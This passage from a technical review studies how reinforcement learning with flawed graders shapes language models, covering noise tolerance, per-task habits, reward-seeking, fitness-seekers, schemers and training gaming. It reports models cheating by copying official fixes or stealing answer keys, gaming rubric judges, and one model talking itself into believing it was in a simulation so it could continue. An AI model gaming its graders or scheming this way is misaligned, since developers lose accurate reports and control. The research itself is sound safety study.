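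This suggests that a few bad graders in a mix may have little effect on general habits. If nine equally weighted environments have $J = 0.7$ and a tenth has $J = -0.5$, the average is 0.58, so a habit that improves accuracy equally everywhere still raises the total score. However, training in the tenth environment would still reinforce wrong answers to its own problems.

### How much random error a policy tolerates

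In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the scores of all responses to a randomly chosen 40 per cent of questions, which gives $J = 0.2$. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. When they reversed the scores for 50 per cent of questions, which makes $J$ zero, training failed.

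Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why reversing a whole group does so little damage. The reversal turns every advantage $A$ in the group into $-A$. If it happens with probability $f$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

which still points the right way as long as $f$ is below one half. They trained Qwen3-8B on simple Python problems, and its average score in two late evaluations was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result with up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, and 2 points lower at 30 per cent. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, losses of around 3 points at the 20 per cent level remain possible.

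Reversing the scores of single responses seems to be worse than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.864 for single responses, though from only two runs, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. One likely reason for the result is that the model learns nothing from a group of sixteen wrong answers if all the scores flip together, whereas a single flip gives one wrong answer, chosen at random, a very large advantage.

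Tolerance also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with rewards reversed on 30 per cent of questions. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen2.5-7B did well, and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. They argue that a strong model's wrong answers often contain good reasoning, so rewarding them still reinforces useful reasoning.

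To test this idea, they ignored correctness and rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space before giving an answer. Rewarding a general habit first helped the intended task and then, as training continued, harmed it. The same could happen if every grader in a mix rewarded such a habit.

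Results with Qwen models may also overstate how much models learn from any reward. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, that model could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for under 4 per cent. This suggests that the Qwen model had already been trained on many of them. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gains, but some of the apparent robustness to noise may come from knowledge the model already had.

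A delay can also become a permanent loss because training budgets are finite. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training settles at an error rate above zero that depends on $J$. NVIDIA's joint stage sets this penalty to zero, so the limit would not apply there.

### What random noise leaves out

In the experiments with randomly flipped scores, the errors depended at most on whether the response was correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random, and those that depend on the problem and the response systematic. The rates of random errors stay constant during training, but the rates of systematic errors can change as the policy learns, which changes $J$. In one of their arithmetic experiments, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, so $J$ measured at the start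 would have been badly misleading.

Still, some systematic errors are mild. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader reject correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the model stopped using it and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally weak test suites for programming problems, which accepted too many programs but still favoured correct ones. The share of false positives did not grow during training, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. This study is probably the best support for the view that ordinary grading errors do limited harm, because its errors were not artificially injected.

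Wrong answer keys can do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier evidence of robustness came from sets of supposedly wrong labels that included correct ones. When they removed the correct labels and trained a model only on wrong answers to mathematics problems, it did 8 to 10 per cent worse than one trained on clean data. Real annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong mathematics labels were the model's own mistakes, so the grader rewarded the errors that the model was inclined to make.

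The argument that many graders act as one already predicts that unrelated errors cancel, so the evidence on random noise matters less to the dispute than it first appears. The two sides disagree about the effect of errors that depend on the response and recur across graders.

### Reward errors that help

Some errors of this kind may also be harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how training moves probability between responses. In their basic model, each response has an adjustable score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. The logit of response $y$ grows at the rate

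$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. A common response with a fairly good reward can thus grow faster than a rare response with an excellent one.

Suppose an excellent response earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and many bad ones earn −1. If the policy gives the excellent response 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 10 per cent, the average reward is −0.8. The logit of the mediocre response then grows at a rate of 0.16 and that of the excellent one at 0.018, about nine times more slowly. Once the mediocre response dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the policy gets little further push towards the excellent one.

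A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1 removes this trap. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. They also find that a wrong reward usually has little effect if it is still below the policy's initial average reward, or if the policy almost never produces the response.

An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed the trap in practice. Each prompt set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint started out much easier for the model, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only that one. Rewarding only responses that met both could instead teach it both. The reverse happened with some pairs of constraints, so strict grading isn't always better.

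This work shows that the size of a shared error doesn't reliably predict its effect, which weakens any argument that treats all of $c$ as damage. It doesn't show that variety makes errors harmless. The analysis covers a single prompt and a simplified policy, and the guarantee for rare responses weakens exponentially with the length of training. In a mix, training on one environment can also make a previously rare response common in another. The same mechanism can also keep the policy stuck on a bad response if that response is common and graders overrate it moderately, even though a correct response would score higher.

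### Graders that are hard to guess

The remaining argument concerns what the policy can work out about its graders. If a prompt asks for a number in a box, a simple checker probably grades the answer. The policy can infer much less from a prompt taken from the middle of a realistic coding session, where the grader might run hidden tests, apply a long rubric, compare two solutions or do several of these at once. Some defenders of variety expect a policy in this position to find it easier to do what the user wants than to guess the scoring.

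The decomposition from the previous section makes this more precise. Suppose the policy considers $n$ graders equally likely. Leaving leniency aside, the expected score of a response is

$$q(y) + c(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(y)$$

This is also the formula for a panel, so a mix behaves like a panel when the policy can't tell which grader will score its response. With 20 equally likely graders whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the last term has a standard deviation of only 0.11. The policy therefore gains little by catering to any one grader's errors.

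But the shared error remains. If every plausible grader overrates confident answers, sounding confident is a safe choice whichever grader is present.

Even the protection against separate flaws assumes that the policy can't learn what its graders prefer. Prompts from different environments often look different, and a policy that meets the same kind of prompt thousands of times doesn't have to reason about the grader, because trial and error can reinforce whatever scores well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded with rubrics. Training led to exploitation of six, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. The other two were never exploited, so some preferences seem hard to find.

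Detailed grading also does not guarantee that serving the user is the easiest way to score well. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model against medical rubrics, using a strong judge. Judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

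## The argument that the policy learns a separate habit for each kind of task

Prompts from a mathematics environment look nothing like prompts from a banking environment. A policy that can tell them apart can exploit each grader's flaws on that grader's own tasks, without having to find one way of behaving that suits both graders. If policies do this, the graders' independent errors don't cancel, and training on a varied mix of tasks produces a collection of flaws, each confined to one kind of task.

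### What telling tasks apart is worth

In the example with 400 tasks, a habit such as ending every response confidently changes the score by an amount $X$, with mean $\mu = 0.1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$ across tasks. As before, a policy that uses the habit everywhere gains 0.10 per task on average, and one that uses it only where it raises the score gains

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) \approx 0.25$$

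where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density.

The gain is larger if the habit has an opposite, such as ending with a list of doubts, and each grader reacts to the opposite equally strongly in the other direction. Choosing the better of the two on every task gains

$$\mathbb{E}|X| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\big(1-2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\big) \approx 0.39 + 0.02 = 0.41$$

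This is about four times the gain from the general habit, and the whole difference comes from independent error. If $\sigma$ were zero, both policies would gain 0.10. If $\mu$ were zero, the general habit would gain nothing and the separate choices would still gain 0.40.

A policy's score can rise while its work gets worse. Suppose the habit also lowers quality by 0.15 wherever the policy uses it, which moves the mean of $X$ to −0.05. If the policy uses the habit only on the 46 per cent of tasks where it still raises the score, its average score rises by 0.18 while average quality falls by 0.07.

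A policy may also be able to sort tasks only into rough groups. The table shows how much the policy gains by choosing either the habit or its opposite for each group, assuming that the 400 tasks are split at random into groups of equal size and that each task has its own grader.

| Groups the policy can tell apart | Average gain per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.41 |

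Sorting tasks into rough groups gains the policy little here because independent grading errors still cancel within each group. But tasks that look alike usually share a grader. If the 400 tasks came in 20 recognisable kinds with one grader each, the policy would only need to tell the 20 kinds apart to get the full 0.41.

### What pushes a network towards one habit or many

A network with too little capacity to store separate habits would have to learn a general one. Capacity is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since a yes or no for each of 400 tasks takes only 400 bits and even small language models typically have hundreds of millions of parameters. A model can also learn a habit from very little data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts trained it to identify its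 maker, yet its answers to users sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models as well.

Shared parameters make the general habit grow faster than the separate ones. In the simple model with one general setting and 400 separate ones, it grew about a hundred times faster, but the advantage shrinks when there are fewer kinds of task. With 21 equally weighted environments, as many as in *Nemotron 3 Super*, and one separate setting for each, the typical push on a separate setting would be $0.4/21$, or about 0.019. The general habit would grow only about five times faster.

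However, if the general habit becomes universal first, it can prevent separate habits from forming. Once every response to a banking task ends confidently, the banking grader never scores any other kind of ending, so training doesn't move the policy away from the habit, even if that grader would have scored a list of doubts higher.

*RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026) proposes that conflict between environments can create separate habits. If one environment rewards hacking, training on it makes the policy more willing to hack, both in general and specifically in situations like that one. Training on the other environments counteracts the general tendency, but part of the conditional tendency survives, presumably because the other environments' prompts look different. On this account, varied training confines a trick to its own environment but doesn't remove it. Betley presents no new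 experiments and describes the idea as far from proven.

In Betley's account, a conditional habit can include beliefs as well as actions. Betley's example is an incident that Anthropic reported. Its model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if it were on the real internet. The model then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, which were genuine. If no training environment ever rewarded the model for stopping there, training would favour whichever conclusion allowed it to continue. The same model might still judge correctly whether a setting was real if a user asked directly.

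How easily a model can recognise a kind of task matters as well. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses without a grader. Earlier work had shown that a model trained only on code with hidden security holes also gives misaligned answers, such as dangerous medical advice, to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of such code and ordinary helpful conversations.

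| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The ordinary conversations almost eliminated the general effect but left a large conditional one. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The behaviour had spread from recipes to other topics connected with fish, so a learned habit need not cover exactly one task.

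Conditional behaviour of this kind can also fade. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, misaligned answers fell to 0.41 per cent even with the Python cue. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue, but low in absolute terms.

Longer training should favour separation. In the example, the general habit can gain at most 0.10, and the other 0.31 requires a policy that distinguishes between tasks. Betley also expects separation in models that have had enough reinforcement learning, and thinks more alignment training probably makes conditional misbehaviour harder to learn. Adding environments may have the opposite effect, because each new one requires another habit, whereas a policy that reasons about what the grader rewards can use the same procedure everywhere. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model,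 proposes that more diverse training makes such reward-seeking more likely.

### Why reward need not become a goal

The view draws on an argument about reward that AI safety researchers have debated since 2022. In methods such as GRPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. The policy can learn from reward without representing it, let alone pursuing it.

A trainer might reward a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what the robot was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving its arm towards it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but no earlier press has strengthened a decision to seek the button. Pressing it might also change the robot's behaviour in ways that conflict with its current goals. The robot would most directly become reward-seeking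 if it chose some actions because it expected them to bring reward, and later presses then strengthened that way of choosing.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably find the highest-reward policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the learner explores far more thoroughly than a real policy can. If a game has a glitch that gives a million points but takes 300 exact moves to trigger, training won't push a policy towards the glitch if the policy never triggers it.

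Critics reply that once a policy understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to score best will earn more reward than simply doing the task wherever the two differ, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Defenders answer that training can strengthen such reasoning only if the policy already does some of it. This condition seems fairly easy for a language model to meet, since it has read a great deal about grading and reinforcement learning before it undergoes any. The defenders' argument therefore shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. One defender estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that trained agents would base their decisions at least partly on reward for its own sake.

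The argument implies that when a policy is trained with a mix of graders, each environment strengthens whatever computations produced high scores there. These computations need not serve a common goal. For example, the policy could learn one trick for the answer checker and another for the test suite without representing either as a way to get reward.

### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In 2026 a critic of the idea that models generally seek reward distinguished two things reinforcement learning can produce. One is a *reflex*, a behaviour that stays the same even when the model has evidence that it no longer works. The other is *flexible pursuit* of reward, in which a model that has such evidence tries another route to a high score.

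Suppose the sandboxes used in training, the isolated computers where the policy runs its code, all had the same security hole. The policy might learn the exact command that exploits it and, as a reflex, keep running that command on users' machines, where it does nothing. A policy engaged in flexible pursuit would notice that the command had failed and look for a different hole.

The critic classed much everyday misbehaviour as reflex, including the stock phrases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which language-model judges had probably rewarded. When a user objects to a phrase, the model can explain accurately why it is off-putting and then keep using it. If the model were trying to please the user, or to please a judge that cared about the user's reaction, it ought to stop.

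This is evidence against reward-seeking in these cases, but it doesn't show that the habits are separate. The critic's own explanation was that the same judges score many kinds of task, so the phrases were rewarded nearly everywhere. That is a shared error that the policy has learned as a general habit, as we would expect if many graders act as one.

The critic's better argument for separate habits was that models behave differently on tasks that look graded and tasks that don't. In some tests, recent models had tried one attack after another to steal an answer key, which the critic accepted as flexible pursuit of a goal. Yet the same models hardly ever cheated in the critic's own daily programming. A model also found narrow tricks when the critic gave it a numerical score to raise, but came closer to what the critic wanted when it got the same criteria as guidance without a score. The critic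 acknowledged that these observations are anecdotal. Another participant pointed out that graded tasks also tend to involve long runs without human supervision, which could explain the difference just as well.

A researcher who studies metagaming disagreed, arguing that growing evidence from many models contradicted the idea that models learn miscellaneous habits. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described to the model. The researcher thought the critic had relied too much on personal experience, when other users regularly saw reward hacking in ordinary programming. The researcher also cited an experiment in which changing models' beliefs about the grader changed their behaviour.

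In reply, the critic conceded that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, that regular reward hacking in ordinary programming was plausible, and that part of the original criticism had been unfairly hostile in tone. The critic maintained that this was consistent with the main claim, that behaviour depends on context. The researcher called that a far weaker claim than the one the critic had seemed to be making.

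After this exchange, no one disputed that flexible pursuit exists. The remaining questions were how much everyday misbehaviour it explains and whether it is sharply distinct from reflexes. One commenter suggested that more varied training would make reflexes sensitive to more features of a situation. A reflex that responds to enough features would be hard to distinguish from pursuit.

### What the view predicts

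If policies learn separate habits, the number of flaws should grow with the number of graders. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training models on mixed tasks, describes a different form of cheating in each of three coding settings. In one, the model retrieved the official fix from the repository's history. In another, it copied a finished implementation from a folder of build files, and in the third, it recovered the code from a parallel source directory.

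All three tricks consist of finding an existing copy of the answer, so a single general habit of searching for one would produce the same pattern as three separate habits. One of the three settings was a benchmark used only for evaluation, so the model can't have learned that trick from being rewarded there. This fits a general habit better than three separate ones.

The view also predicts little transfer. Repairing one grader should remove the habit that grader rewarded and leave the other habits in place, and a policy that games one environment should be no more likely to game another that looks different. A habit based on shared error, by contrast, would survive the repair of any single grader because the rest would still reward it.

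Habits should also persist where they no longer help. Tülu 3 learned to solve some mathematics problems with a Python library it couldn't run, so it made up the output. The habit came from one dataset whose prompts often contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50 per cent more often and its accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers, had not removed the habit. Murray and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen habits from earlier training, so habits may not always persist.

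Another experiment by Murray and colleagues suggests that habits can be partly separate and partly general. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventors, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also rejected true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users in many situations. When the researchers trained the model on varying numbers of inventor examples without the rest of the set, it rejected fewer true claims. The habit had its own trigger, but its strength depended partly on training with other kinds of prompt.

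## The argument that the policy learns to satisfy whichever grader is present

A policy could also handle many graders by learning a single procedure for working out what the current grader rewards and supplying it. This would be rewarded even if the graders shared no particular mistake, because the score always comes from the current grader. Such a policy might end its answer confidently for one grader and list its doubts for another. If a grader is accurate, the policy will do the task well.

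*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this disposition reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score highly without seeking reward, since reward need not become its goal, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues. For example, one game-playing program learned to drive a boat in circles and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, without any awareness of the scoring.

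By this definition, a model can be reward-seeking in some settings and not in others. It might reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training, but rely on simple habits in ordinary chat.

### What guessing gains on a new task

In the earlier example, graders on 400 tasks reacted to a confident ending with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the policy now meets a new task with its own grader. It can use the habit or its opposite, and it has no scores from this task to learn from. If it guesses the direction of the grader's flaw correctly with probability $a$, whatever the size of the flaw, its expected gain is

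$$a\,\mathbb{E}|X| - (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}|X| = (2a-1)\,\mathbb{E}|X|$$

The average size of the reaction, $\mathbb{E}|X|$, is about 0.41, so a policy that guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time gains about 0.24. A policy with the fixed habit gains 0.10. A policy with separate habits has none for this task, so at best it falls back on the general habit.

| Policy | Familiar task | New task | New task, if graders share no error |
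|---|---|---|---|
| One habit everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A separate habit for each task | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Guessing, correct 80% of the time | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Guessing beats the fixed habit once the guesses are right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Whether a real policy can guess that accurately depends on how much the prompt reveals about the scoring, which is a good deal when a test file is visible but may be very little in an ordinary request.

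On familiar tasks, separate habits do better than guessing, because training has already fitted each habit to what its grader rewards. In this example, a policy with separate habits would get more reward overall than one that guesses, unless more than about half of its tasks were new. But a policy can also use habits where it has them and guess elsewhere. The case for reward-seeking is therefore strongest for training runs that keep introducing new kinds of task.

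### How this differs from exploiting a shared error

If many graders act as one, training pushes the policy towards $q + c$, true quality plus shared error. A reward-seeking policy that recognises grader $j$ instead optimises for $q + c + u_j$, where $u_j$ is that grader's independent error. The independent errors don't cancel, because the policy responds to one grader at a time. In that case, adding separately built graders protects the intended task only to the extent that it makes each grader harder to identify.

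The two views predict the same behaviour when nothing in the prompt reveals the grader, because the policy's best guess is then also $q + c$. A preference for confident answers on such prompts could therefore come from a fixed habit or from a guess about the grader.

The two explanations predict different behavior when the graders change, because a reward-seeking policy adapts to the graders and a fixed habit does not. Suppose developers corrected every grader that overrated confident endings. A policy with a fixed habit would keep writing them until further training gradually removed the habit, which would solve the problem. A reward-seeking policy would stop once it had evidence of the change, but it might then look for another flaw, in which case the correction would only have redirected it.

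*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that such policies would adapt to a new reward after little training, since they would mainly have to update a belief. If they had learned to trust developers' descriptions of the scoring, a sentence in the prompt might be enough. Højmark and colleagues used the same difference as a test and found that OpenAI's o3 model sided with the grader more often as training progressed.

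### Why training might favour reward-seeking

The *behavioral selection model*, which Højmark and colleagues credit to Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, gives a general reason to expect reward-seeking. It treats a policy as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the policy's actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring actions. The model predicts which patterns will last from how the policy's actions affect the score and how the score affects each pattern's influence on later behaviour.

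Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the policy expects to bring about a certain result. A motivation lasts if pursuing its result also raises the score. Suppose the score on a programming task combines the number of tests passed with a reward model's rating, and a few of the tests are incorrect. A policy motivated to write correct code loses points on the incorrect tests. A policy motivated to pass the tests earns those points but doesn't try to raise the rating. Only a policy motivated to score well tries to do both.

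Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) sorts the motivations that score highest into three families. *Fitness-seekers* pursue the score, the influence it brings, or something closely tied to these. *Schemers* pursue high scores as a means to something that influence would later bring them, such as long-term power. The third family is a mix of narrower motivations that together produce high scores, much like the separate habits of the previous view.

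All three families can score equally well, so the score doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, which include the behaviour a model learned before reinforcement learning and any tendency of training to favour simple goals.

The main argument against the patchwork again concerns new tasks. When a policy has no suitable narrow motivation for an environment but can tell what would score well there, training strengthens the general motivation that led it to work that out. Each new environment can strengthen that motivation. But if a training run uses only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motivation for each would be enough. By this reasoning, a run with 21 environments is more likely to produce separate narrow motivations than one with hundreds.

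### A toy model of the transition

*Physics of RL* expresses this reasoning in equations. It divides a policy's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The expected reward in one environment is then

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the probability that an attempt reasons about reward, $s$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $l$ is the average reward of the others. The post calls $l$ the local skill, since it may consist of methods that work in one environment only.

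The difference $s - l$ is the *skill gap*. If it is positive, attempts that include reasoning about reward score better, and training makes them more common. Both skills improve with practice up to the same maximum, and the policy practices each skill only in its own kind of attempt. A skill's *learnability* is how fast it improves for a given amount of practice.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may start with an advantage that the local skill improves too slowly to overcome, or it may start without one but improve fast enough to gain it, perhaps because thinking about the scoring leads the policy to try more effective strategies.

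*Transfer* between environments also matters. If the policy reasons about reward more often in one environment, it will do so somewhat more often in others, and skills can transfer in the same way.

The equations below are a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, so their details may differ from the original. Let $p$, $s$ and $l$ each be a logistic function of one adjustable setting, and let training follow the gradient of expected reward. Take $N$ identical environments, each of which passes on a fraction $c$ of its push towards reward-seeking to every other environment. If local skills don't transfer at all, then

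$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \big[1+(N-1)c\big]\,p^2(1-p)^2\,(s-l)$$

$$\frac{dl}{dt} = \kappa\,(1-p)\,l^2(1-l)^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the learnability of the local skill relative to the speed at which $p$ responds to training. The factor $p^2$ makes a rare strategy spread slowly, because few attempts use it and training has little to reinforce. Such rich-get-richer dynamics are also a subject of Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

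The result is a race. Reward-seeking spreads as long as $s$ is greater than $l$, but the local skill keeps improving and removes the advantage when it catches up. While $p$ is small, the first equation is approximately

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{p}\right) = -\big[1+(N-1)c\big](s-l)$$

Suppose that $s$ is 0.5, that $l$ starts at 0.2, and that $\kappa$ is 1. Treat $s$ as constant for now, since it gets little practice while $p$ is small. The sum of the skill gap over the whole race is then

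$$\int_{0.2}^{0.5}\frac{0.5-l}{l^2(1-l)^2}\,dl = 1.125$$

If the policy initially reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts, $1/p$ starts at 100. With one environment it falls to about 99 before the local skill catches up, so reward-seeking stays rare. For reward-seeking to take over, $1/p$ has to fall by roughly 100, which requires the factor in square brackets to be about 89. If $c$ is 0.1, that takes about 900 environments. A policy that starts at 0.1 per cent needs about 9,000.

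More environments can therefore change the outcome even when $p$ starts very small, because they all strengthen the same general tendency to reason about reward, while each local skill is built up in only one environment. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern, with the number of environments needed rising as the starting $p$ falls, roughly in a straight line on log-log axes. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave similar results.

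Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) gives a similar example of training diversity causing a sudden transition, and adds a second way for reward-seeking to spread. Larger models may understand their oversight better, so gaming it would increase their reward in more environments. Apollo Research presents both examples as simplified models, not as predictions about real systems.

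### Transfer, cost and the arithmetic objection

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that local skills don't transfer. If they transferred as readily as the tendency to reason about reward does, both would grow faster by the same factor, and adding environments would give neither an advantage. Let $c_l$ be the transfer rate of local skill. Reward-seeking gains at most a factor of $c/c_l$ over local skill, however many environments there are. In the example with a starting $p$ of 1 per cent, reward-seeking needs a factor of about 89, so local skill would have to transfer at a rate of no more than about 0.001.

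That seems implausibly low for a language model. Training on the 400 environments of *RLVE* improved results on environments the policy had never seen, so ordinary skills evidently transfer. But two of the toy model's other simplifications work against reward-seeking. The model holds $s$ constant, although skill at reasoning about reward could also improve and transfer during the race. It also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. But a policy that has learned to program can use that skill in both kinds of attempt, which might preserve the skill gap. According to the post, correcting this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely.

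A commenter on the post objected that the model should account for the resources needed to acquire and use skills. Reasoning about the grader takes up space that the policy could use for the task, and some training setups penalize long responses. If such reasoning only adds a step to work the policy must do anyway, the policy may gain more by improving the work itself. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 per attempt ends the race when the local skill reaches 0.4. The summed advantage falls from 1.125 to 0.55, so reward-seeking needs about 1,800 environments instead of 900. The commenter pointed out that accounting for resources can also favour reward-seeking, since one general method may need the fewest resources to reach a given score if it replaces hundreds of local ones.

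The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalizes across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking. This is a serious limitation of the argument from diversity. The equations don't mention reward, and $p$ could equally be the probability of checking one's calculations or reading the instructions carefully. The toy model explains why varied training favours widely useful patterns, and defenders of variety also believe that it does. To conclude that it favours reward-seeking in particular, we must also assume that reasoning about the grader scores better than honest work using the same skills. That seems likely where graders have flaws that the policy can guess, and doubtful where they are accurate.

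Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, provide some independent support for the transfer step, though their subject is problem-solving and not reward-seeking. They analyse a simplified policy that first chooses a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. After training on the prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the probability that it chooses strategy $z$ on a new prompt $x'$ satisfies

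$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $\pi_t$ is the policy after training for time $t$, and $c(x', x_i)$ measures the overlap between the policy's internal representations of the two prompts. Suppose the new prompt has an overlap of 0.1 with each of ten training prompts. If training doubled a strategy's probability on all ten, the strategy's weight on the new prompt doubles as well. If training doubled it on only one, the weight rises by just 7 per cent. The result assumes that these representations stay fixed during training and that the training prompts don't overlap with one another.

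Cheng and colleagues also show that, after long training in this model, the policy keeps only the strategies that work on the largest overlap-weighted share of training prompts, in the same relative proportions as before training. For reward-seeking, this means that if honest work and reasoning about the grader both succeed on every related prompt, the policy keeps both, and variety gives neither an advantage. But if a flawed grader rejects honest work on a few prompts where reasoning about the grader succeeds, the policy keeps only reasoning about the grader.

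Real training stops well short of this limit. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell only from 3.24 to 2.66. A real policy would also sometimes guess wrongly about the grader, and honest work could earn more reward if it failed less often than those guesses did.

### Reward as an end and as a means

A model is *training gaming* if it understands that it is in training and adapts its behaviour to score well, instead of directly pursuing what its developers intended. It may value reward itself, or expect a high score to serve some other goal. *Fitness-Seekers* traces this distinction to earlier work on AI risk by Ajeya Cotra (2021), who contrasted the sycophant with the schemer, and Joe Carlsmith (2023), who called the first kind of model a terminal training-gamer and the second an instrumental one.

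A policy that detects a mistake in a test might hard-code the wrong answer to get the point, or to protect a goal that training could change if the score were low. The action and the score are the same in both cases, so training reinforces both motives equally. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because their method measures only whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader.

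In principle, a developer could use an *honest test* to distinguish a model that values only its current reward from one protecting a longer-term goal. The developer truthfully offers the model control over its own reward in an isolated setting, where accepting will reveal its motives. The first model should accept, while the second has a reason to decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any such question with long reasoning about what the test was really for, including what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and this reasoning was compatible with nearly any interpretation.

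Training gaming is also distinct from metagaming. A model can reason about its grader and then ignore the grader's preferences. It can also seek reward without metagaming if the task description includes the scoring criteria.

### Other goals that training could favour

A model trained to score well could pursue something close to reward instead of reward itself. Mallen therefore introduced the wider category of fitness-seekers, and *Fitness-Seekers* describes three idealized types.

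The first type seeks reward on the current episode, the set of actions that share a score. Such a model has little reason to help another copy of itself on a different task. If a developer used it to monitor that copy, it would probably report misbehaviour whenever it expected a reward for reporting it.

The second seeks the return on each individual action. At step $t$, the return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

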